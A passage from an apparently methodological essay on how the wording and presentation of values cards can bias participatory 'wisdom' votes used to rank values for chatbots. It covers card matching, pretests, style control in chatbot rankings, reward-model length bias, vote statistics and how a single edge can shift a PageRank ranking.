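| Second policy | ROUTINES that would help the user keep going | OPPORTUNITIES to guide the user towards their passions |
| Third policy | PRIDE the user feels after a disciplined effort | WAYS the user could make other people curious |

Each list now has 24 words and about 40 syllables. This makes their reading levels similar by the usual formulas, which are based on syllable counts and sentence length. These formulas don't account for short words that are unfamiliar to some readers or mean something different to them, such as "grace", so organisers should also ask a few people from different backgrounds to explain each line. To match the tone, each card has one fairly emotional word, "pride" or "passions".

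The rewrite removes the most vivid line on either card, about the user's eyes lighting up. ChatGPT can't see the user's eyes in a typed conversation, but someone who holds the value might explain that they took the image to mean sudden excitement rather than mild interest. In that case, the new line would direct attention to something different, which makes it a different value by the test in the previous section. "MOMENTS when a subject suddenly excites the user" would be better, and is also eight words long.

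The organisers would then write other renderings, preferably using different writers or language models, so that the vote doesn't depend on one lucky phrase or one writer's habits. These need as much care as the first. For example, changing the line about pride to the warmer "JOY the user feels when persistence pays off" would add the condition that the effort succeeds, although people can also be proud of an effort that fails.

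### Approval and pretests

The participant behind "Religious Adherence" asked for the same change to her card three times without getting it. Approval is a check only if a refusal stops the card from being used. It also helps to ask specific questions, such as whether the card leaves out anything the person attends to or adds anything they don't, because people may agree out of politeness when asked whether it represents them well.

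People who hold a value want their card to be attractive, so they are better at noticing what it lacks than what gives it an unfair advantage. The other side is more likely to notice unfair advantages. Organisers could ask people who favour discipline to mark any words on the curiosity card that seem designed to win votes, and ask people who favour curiosity to do the same with the discipline card. Some would mark everything, but a phrase that most of them mark should be reconsidered.

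In the pretest, a separate group would see the actual pairs of cards and say which card in each pair is better written, since cards that get the same score alone may not seem equal together. Organisers could also ask which card people think the organisers want to win. This adapts an idea from personality testing. *Multidimensional Forced-Choice CAT With Dominance Items* describes asking people to choose the flattering answer on purpose to find out when it becomes obvious. People who can spot the favoured card won't necessarily vote for it, but if most of them name the same one, the wording may be revealing a preference.

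Pretesting is difficult mainly because people may think a card is better written when they like its value. If most of the pretest group preferred curiosity, they might rate its card higher even if both cards were equally well written. The organisers would then make the curiosity card worse to even out the ratings, which would put the more popular value at an unfair disadvantage. They could reduce this risk by recruiting equal numbers of people who favour each value, so that their preferences roughly cancel out.

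Pretests also require many judgments. With 100 people, the margin of error on an even split is about 10 percentage points, and halving that margin takes 400 people. The American graph had 100 edges, so pretesting each pair on 100 people would take 10,000 judgments, compared with at most 1,500 votes in the trial. Organisers with a limited budget might pretest only the pairs that affect which values rank highest.

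### Length caps, shared prompts and plain wording

A length cap is easy to set but does little to equalise lengths unless it is tight. Aharoni and colleagues capped GPT-4's moral explanations at 600 characters because its first answers were much longer than the students'. Its longest answer under the cap was only 467 characters, so the cap was too loose to make the two sets equal. They didn't shorten GPT-4's answers further because they wanted to keep its natural style. That made sense in a study of how people respond to GPT-4, but organisers of a wisdom vote have no reason to preserve the model's style, so they should set a narrow range, such as 22 to 26 words for the policies, instead of a maximum.

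Using the same prompt for every card also doesn't ensure that the cards match. It prevents organisers from openly favouring one value, but the model still works from different interviews, and some values may be easier for it to describe. The discipline and curiosity cards came from the same process, yet one summary was three times as long as the other. A shared prompt needs specific targets, and someone has to check that the cards meet them.

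Plain wording has better evidence behind it. Personality researchers have tried rewriting test statements so that neither agreeing nor disagreeing seems clearly more desirable. In *Social desirability in personality inventories* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2013), psychology undergraduates did this by following written instructions. Their statements were less loaded, and the test still measured much the same five traits about as reliably, but the researchers called the technique "no miracle cure".

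Bäckström and Björklund later had students rate the desirability of 200 standard statements and 120 neutrally worded ones from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral (*The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, 2020). The standard statements averaged 6.55 and the neutrally worded ones 5.67, so rewriting removed more than half of the distance from 5. In *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* (2023), they argue that pairing statements doesn't remove the influence of desirability, and they recommend neutral wording in any test format.

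However, their examples show how easily neutral wording changes the meaning. They replaced "Like order" with "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order", which describes a much fussier person. "Avoid contact with others" became "Feel at ease even with being alone", which many sociable people could say of themselves. This may be acceptable in a personality test if the new statement still measures the same broad trait, but on a values card it would mean that people were voting on a different value.

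### Warnings and hidden authors

A warning such as "Judge the value, not how well the card is written" is easy to add and doesn't change either card. A similar caution weakened the advantage of rhyming sayings, though participants may have been trying to show that they hadn't been fooled. Voters could also overreact and mark down an eloquent card because they suspect a trick, which would penalise people whose value is easy to express well.

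A warning might work better if it asked voters to write down, in their own words, what a person with each value would pay attention to before they vote. This would make them read past the title and show organisers whether they had understood the card. It would also add time to a process that half of the participants in the American trial finished within 15 minutes. Any warning should supplement matching rather than replace it, because it relies on voters noticing an influence they may not be aware of.

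When some cards come from people and others from a model, hiding who wrote each one keeps prejudice for or against AI writing from affecting readers' judgments. This works only if the style doesn't reveal the author, so it helps to edit all the cards to one template. If a model helped write every card, organisers can tell everyone so instead.

### A story for each direction

Matching the cards would achieve little if voters then read a persuasive story for one side only, like the astronomy story in the American trial. Organisers could write one for each direction, with the same length and structure:

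| From curiosity to discipline | From discipline to curiosity |
|---|---|
| I used to follow whatever interested me. I started guitar, then pottery, and gave up each within weeks. Then a friend suggested practising for twenty minutes every evening. By spring I could play a whole song, and I was proud of it. | I used to make myself practise every evening. I learned the pieces on my list, and dreaded each session. Then a friend asked me which songs I really loved. By spring I could play one of them, and I was enjoying it. |

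Each story has 42 words and describes one problem, one piece of help from a friend and one success. A sensible voter might say that both narrators became wiser, because each lacked what the other had too much of. A vote on only one story would not have shown this. If voters approve of both changes about equally, the organisers have no good reason to draw an edge.

But making the stories equally strong can be unfair. Suppose one story describes a person who learns to care about the feelings of someone they used to mock. An honest story about the opposite change would be hard to write, and this difficulty is evidence about the two values. A skilled writer could make it convincing only by inventing an unusual case or leaving out the victim. Organisers should therefore give both directions the same space and effort, and let people who hold each value suggest the best true reasons for it. They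 should not keep improving the weaker story until it persuades as many people as the stronger one.

### Why an AI judge is a poor check

Some language models seem to favour formatted text more than people do, so organisers who use one to avoid expensive human pretests could misjudge whether two cards are equally well written. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models on pairs of answers with the same content, one with formatting such as headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, four of the models chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

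The human figure is rough because it comes from only two readers, one of them Soumik, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs. The true human preference could plausibly be as high as 70%, which is close to the figure for the least biased of the four models but far from the figure for the most biased. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has shown whether current ones have the same preference. The answers covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and creative writing, and the models' preference for formatting was weakest in creative writing, so the size of the bias for values cards is unknown.

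Matched cards all have the same format, so this bias would not affect them directly. But a judge that reacts strongly to something people barely care about may also miss something they do care about, such as a phrase that sounds condescending to religious readers. It could reject a pair that people find equal or approve one they find unequal.

The models also differed on length. Soumik gave them answers alongside padded versions averaging nearly three times the length. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models tended to favour the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. An organiser relying on Llama might therefore shorten a card that one relying on Claude would lengthen.

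Asking the models to reason step by step reduced some models' preference for formatting but did not remove it. It also gave GPT-4o, which had been neutral about length, a preference for longer answers. Language models can still help with matching, for example by counting words or listing possibly loaded phrases, but the reactions of people like the voters should be the test of whether two cards are equally well written.

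### What matching can remove

Matching can delete detail. Someone whose value has six parts has to drop or combine some of them to fit a template with three, which makes the value look simpler than it is. Someone who cares about one thing has to pad the list, so their value looks richer than it is. Organisers can reduce the damage by matching each pair separately, so that a pair of complex values gets a longer template than a pair of simple ones, but this doesn't help when a complex value is paired with a simple one.

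The template may suit some values better than others. In the published interview about abortion, the participant quoted the commandment "Thou shalt not kill", and the chatbot kept asking what she paid attention to when making decisions. A list of things to notice works well for a value like curiosity, but a commandment forbids an act whatever else the person notices. Klingefjord and colleagues would reply that the interview should find the value behind the rule. But for some believers obedience is part of living well, and a card that turns it into a list of feelings and situations describes it in terms that aren't their own.

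Emotional tone raises the same difficulty. A person who believes that abortion is killing may feel that a calm card misrepresents the value, because urgency is part of what they want to express. If organisers make every card equally calm, they favour values that people hold calmly, but making both cards urgent would distort the other side. When people who hold a value insist that its tone matters, organisers should keep the difference and record it rather than pretend that the cards match.

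Some differences that nobody thought to measure will also remain. Only the matched curiosity card is about the user's effect on other people, and "passions" is a more fashionable word than "routines". Organisers can fix these differences when they notice them, but two cards that match on every measure can still differ in rhythm or in how familiar their phrases are to particular voters.

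## Measuring and correcting for presentation in the votes

Even carefully matched cards can differ in ways nobody noticed, so organisers also need to work out from the votes how much the writing mattered. They can do this by showing each value in several wordings and recording which one each voter saw.

### A model of one vote

Statisticians measure shifts in votes in log-odds rather than percentages, because a phrase that moves an even split by ten points can't add ten points to a 95% majority. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of voters who choose value B over value A. A share of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has 0.41 and 73% has about 1. Shares below 50% have negative log-odds, so 40% has −0.41.

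A simple model of the vote is

log-odds that voters judge B wiser = [*v*(B) − *v*(A)] + *β*[*x*(B) − *x*(A)] + [*r*(B) − *r*(A)].

The difference in *v* is how strongly voters would favour B if the writing gave neither card an advantage, which is what organisers want to know. *x* is a measurable feature of the text, such as its length or whether it is plain (0) or polished (1). *β* is how much one extra unit of that feature adds to the log-odds. *r*, the rendering effect, is everything else about a particular wording that wins or loses votes, such as a lucky phrase. The earlier notation combined *βx* and *r* in a single number, *t*.

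The model describes voters' opinions, so a higher *v* doesn't prove that a value is wiser. A difference near zero is also ambiguous because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, models of this kind don't distinguish people with a weak preference from people who have no preference but answer anyway.

In the American trial, participants said whether a narrator who moved from A to B had become wiser. A model of those votes needs two more terms:

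log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *s* + [*v*(B) − *v*(A)] + *β*[*x*(B) − *x*(A)] + [*r*(B) − *r*(A)].

Here *a* is voters' general readiness to approve of a change, and *s* is the persuasive effect of the story. To separate these from the difference between the values, organisers need a story in each direction, and the two stories must be equally persuasive. Reversing the direction then changes the sign of every term about the cards but leaves *a* and *s* unchanged.

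Suppose 70% of voters approve of a story about moving from A to B, and 60% of another group approve of a story about moving from B to A. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41. Half the difference is 0.22, which means that B would win about 55% of votes in a straight choice. A trial with only the first story would have put support for B at 70%, and a trial with only the second would have wrongly shown A ahead.

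### An experiment with plain and polished texts

Organisers can estimate *β* by writing a plain and a polished version of each value and showing each combination to a different group of voters. The table gives invented results, with log-odds in brackets.

| Share judging B wiser | A is plain | A is polished |
|---|---|---|
| B is plain | 55% (0.20) | 44% (−0.24) |
| B is polished | 65% (0.62) | 54% (0.16) |

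The log-odds should equal the value difference plus *β* when only B is polished, and the value difference minus *β* when only A is polished. Adding the two results cancels *β* and leaves 0.38, which is twice the value difference, so the value difference is 0.19. Subtracting the second result from the first gives 0.86, or twice *β*, so *β*, the effect of polish, is 0.43. As a check on the value difference, the results from the two groups who saw equally polished cards average 0.18, close to 0.19.

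So B would win about 55% of votes if both texts were equally polished. But polish has more than twice the effect of the difference between the values, enough to turn an even split into about 61% for the polished text. If only A is polished, A wins by 56% to 44%. Organisers who had only those two texts would draw the edge in the wrong direction, however many voters they recruited.

The experiment can also show whether polish helps both values equally. Compared with using two plain cards, polishing only B's card raises B's log-odds by 0.42 and polishing only A's lowers them by 0.44, so polish helps both about equally in this example. If polishing B's card had instead raised B's log-odds by 0.6 and polishing A's had lowered them by only 0.2, B would have won 55% of votes between plain cards and 65% between polished ones. This could happen if B is a subtle idea that is hard to express plainly.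 The measured difference between the values would then depend on the level of polish, and organisers would have to say which level their result was for.

### Sampling wordings as well as people

All the votes in this experiment are about four texts. If the polished version of B echoes a popular hymn, organisers could mistake the effect of the hymn for an effect of polish. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, warn that using too few examples can mislead researchers about what they have tested and how widely the result applies.

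The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that if researchers running language experiments treat only the participants as a sample, they can say how other people would respond to the same words, but not how anyone would respond to different words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, argue that this problem is common in social psychology and largely ignored. They recommend mixed models, which estimate together how much results vary between participants and between items. For values cards, this means treating *r* as a random draw and estimating how much it varies from one wording to another.

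Suppose rendering effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the true value difference is 0.19 in favour of B. The table shows how often A would still win when both renderings are equally polished, even with unlimited voters.

| Wordings of each value | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 20 | 2% |

The 0.3 figure is invented, because nobody has measured how much votes vary between wordings of the same value. If it is roughly right, an organiser with one wording per value and a million voters would get about a third of such close pairs wrong.

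Ignoring this variation can also make an effect appear where there is none. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated language experiments to see how often different statistical tests give false positives. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the people or only the words as a sample gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which would be half the time or more at the usual 5% threshold. Tests that allowed for both kinds of variation were very conservative when either kind was small, which can make real effects harder to detect.

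In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) disagrees with the usual advice to use dozens of items and report the average. He thinks five to ten can be more than enough if researchers choose them carefully and look at the result for each one. In one experiment he reanalysed, people chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, they chose Black partners about equally often whichever pose the partners held, but pose had a significant effect for roughly half of the individual partners. People chose one man 47% of the time in one pose and 13% in the other.

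Similarly, polish could have an average effect of zero because one phrase attracts voters and another puts them off, so organisers should plot the votes for each wording. But an edge depends on the average across wordings, and in the example above, five wordings of each value would still give the wrong winner about one time in six.

### How many votes it takes

Suppose organisers want to know whether polishing one card changes its share of the vote from 50% to 55%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of independent votes they need in each condition is

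2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

In this formula, 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when opinion is evenly split, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.05 is the size of the shift. Comparing two conditions would take about 3,140 votes for one pair of cards. The American trial collected at most 1,500 votes total, spread over 100 or more pairs.

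These votes have to be independent, and three votes from the same person usually aren't. If each participant casts three votes in the same condition, and the correlation between those votes is 0.1, organisers need about 20% more votes, for a total of nearly 1,900 per condition.

Organisers could get by with fewer votes by comparing voters who see only B polished with voters who see only A polished. If polishing one card raises its share of the vote by five points, these two groups should differ by ten. Detecting a difference twice as large takes only a quarter as many votes, or about 390 per condition.

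They could also estimate one average effect across many pairs. If the American trial had randomly assigned half of its 1,500 votes to each of these two conditions, it could have detected an average polish effect of roughly four points per card. This would have shown whether writing affected votes on average, but not whether any particular edge was right, because distinguishing a 55% majority from an even split takes about 785 votes on that pair alone.

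### Style control in chatbot rankings

The best-known corrections of this kind come from rankings of chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference between the two strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for length, headers, bold text and lists, so its model matches the one above except for the rendering effects.

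For each feature, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, divided the difference between the two answers by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS noted that longer answers may also be better, and that finding out would require randomised trials.

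In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied a similar correction to a benchmark in which a language model compares each chatbot's answers with a baseline model's. They fitted a regression with terms for the chatbot, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate how often each chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Before the correction, a version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%.

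The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena's (a correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94), though the improvement was not quite statistically significant. Dubois and colleagues limited how much the length term could explain. Otherwise, a developer could raise a chatbot's corrected score by cutting short the answers it was bad at, because the correction would treat those losses as an effect of brevity.

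Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that style control has been the default on Arena.ai, Chatbot Arena's successor, since May 2025. They used the method to compare chatbots trained by ten AI agents with one that NVIDIA had trained from the same starting point. In the first round, NVIDIA's chatbot led the best agent-trained chatbot by 1,182 points to 1,161, but with style control the scores were 1,095 and 1,094.

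Some of the estimates for individual features were much less certain. The coefficient for bold text was 0.22 in the first round, with 795 votes, and −0.01 in the second, with 1,096. For length, it was 0.17 and then 0.39. Answers with more list items clearly did better in both rounds, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.22. A wisdom vote of about this size might also show that one feature of style matters but give only rough estimates for the others.

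### Why one text per value is not enough

Organisers can't apply this correction to votes like those in the American trial, because each value had only one text. If they raise *β* by 0.1 per word and lower each card's *v* by 0.1 for every word it contains, the predicted votes stay the same, so different values of *β* fit the data equally well. A statistics program may still produce an estimate, but it will come from the program's built-in assumptions.

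Chatbots avoid this problem because each one writes many answers of different lengths, though the variation can still be too small. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length control requires some long and some short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. It suggests asking models for longer or shorter answers where necessary. Organisers of a wisdom vote could likewise ask for longer or shorter cards.

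Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, show what is possible when lengths vary. They studied reward models, which developers train to predict which responses people prefer. In one test, a reward model compared a sentence containing a stereotype with an irrelevant sentence. The irrelevant sentences were shorter (6.6 words on average, against 8.4), so a model that liked length might seem to like stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez fitted

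log-odds = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (difference in length),

and took *β*₀ as the result at equal length. As a second check, they replaced the irrelevant sentences with others of matching length. For one model, the log-odds of choosing the irrelevant sentence were −1.90 before the correction, −1.92 after it and −2.16 with the new sentences. The irrelevant sentence won only 10% to 13% of the time in each case, so length did not explain the result.

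The method worked because the length difference varied across 2,123 pairs. In another test, which swapped pronouns, the length always changed by the same amount, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez could not separate its effect from that of the pronouns. Organisers with one text per value likewise cannot separate the effect of length from that of the value.

Their results also support matching cards in advance. On pairs of short scenarios, the five models they studied most closely all favoured the longer one. Correcting for this changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, because the right and wrong answers were about equally long on average.

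### Correcting too much

Attempts to remove a preference for length can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models pairs of answers to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. The right answer was either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477), and the wrong answers averaged 184 words. A reward model with no length bias should choose the right answer equally often in both cases.

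An older reward model chose the right answer more often when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, chose the right answer less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. But they compared different models, not the same model with and without the selected data, so other differences between the models could also have contributed.

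To correct the bias, the researchers found a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes padded answers from concise ones, and removed it. This reduced the bias in both directions and lowered accuracy on a general test only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar intervention did not fix the models' tendency to agree with users, which was too closely tied to useful information. In a wisdom vote, too, length may be easier to correct for than something like a flattering tone.

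Overcorrecting for length is a particular danger when the wiser value takes more words to describe. Suppose B has 20 more words than A because it lists two more things to attend to, and B wins 58% of the vote (log-odds of 0.32). Across the graph, every ten extra words go with a 0.2 increase in log-odds. Half of this increase is caused by length itself, and the other half arises because longer cards tend to contain more good ideas.

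If organisers subtract the full 0.4 for B's extra words, they also penalise B for its additional content, and it loses with a 48% share. If they subtract only the 0.2 due to length itself, B keeps 53% and wins.

To avoid this, organisers should estimate *β* from different wordings of the same value, as in the experiment with plain and polished texts. Longer and shorter versions of one card contain the same ideas, so a difference in their votes can't come from the ideas. Organisers should also be wary of asking how B would do at A's length. It may be impossible to fit four considerations into the space of two and keep them readable, in which case the answer would describe a card that can't exist.

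Anyone correcting votes for style also has to decide what counts as style. *MedArena* (2026), a comparison of chatbots by clinicians, corrects for whether an answer has citations, although a doctor might have good reason to prefer an answer with sources. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends style control to emoji and emotional tone. In a wisdom vote, correcting for emotional tone would be unfair to values whose supporters insist on an urgent tone.

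A large French dataset shows how hard it is to tell whether a correction has helped. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot comparison site run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 chatbots at least ten places in the ranking. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and Mistral Large fell 33.

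They then compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Correcting for formatting alone slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, although none of the differences was statistically clear. With the broadest test, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. If style were only a distraction, the correction should have raised these correlations.

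Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that better chatbots may also write better-organised answers, and that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed can separate the two. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side until then. That would suit a moral graph too, but organisers would have no independent test of wisdom to compare the rankings with.

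The effect of style may also depend on the subject. In the French data, the same increase in bold text was associated with 64% higher odds of winning for questions about politics and government, but only 15% higher odds for questions about education. A *β* estimated from votes about homework may therefore not apply to votes about abortion.

### How one edge can change the ranking

An error in one edge can affect the scores of cards that the edge doesn't connect, because PageRank passes each card's score on to the cards that voters judged wiser. In a graph of six cards, for example, suppose voters judge A wiser than D, E and F, and C wiser than B. The only other edge is between A and B, the pair from the invented experiment. The table shows the PageRank scores with the usual settings (a damping factor of 0.85, and any card that loses to no other card shares its score equally among all six).

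| Card | B judged wiser than A | A judged wiser than B | No edge between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | **0.42** | **0.38** |
| B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| C | **0.29** | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| D, E and F (each) | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If voters judge B wiser than A, the score A receives from D, E and F passes to B and then to C, which ranks first. If only A's card is polished and the edge flips, so that voters judge A wiser than B, that score stays with A, which ranks first instead. C's score falls by half, although nobody has changed their mind about C. Developers training a chatbot on the top value would then use A because its card was polished. Even dropping the edge as too close to call would put A first.

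A flipped edge can also hide a real conflict. Suppose voters judge A wiser than C and C wiser than B. If they also judge B wiser than A, the three cards form a loop, and organisers can see that the votes have produced no consistent order. If polish flips the edge between A and B, the loop disappears and A looks like a clear winner. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the edges of the one loop in their graph when they computed the ranking.

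Organisers can't collect thousands of votes on every edge, but they can find the edges that most affect the result. In a graph with 100 edges, a computer can reverse or remove each one in turn and list those that change the top card. The organisers can then write more versions of the cards those edges connect and collect more votes on them.

The organisers can also measure how uncertain the whole ranking is. They repeatedly draw a random sample from their existing voters and wordings, correct the votes, rebuild the graph and note which card comes first. If C comes first in 60% of these samples and A in 40%, they should report both as possible winners.
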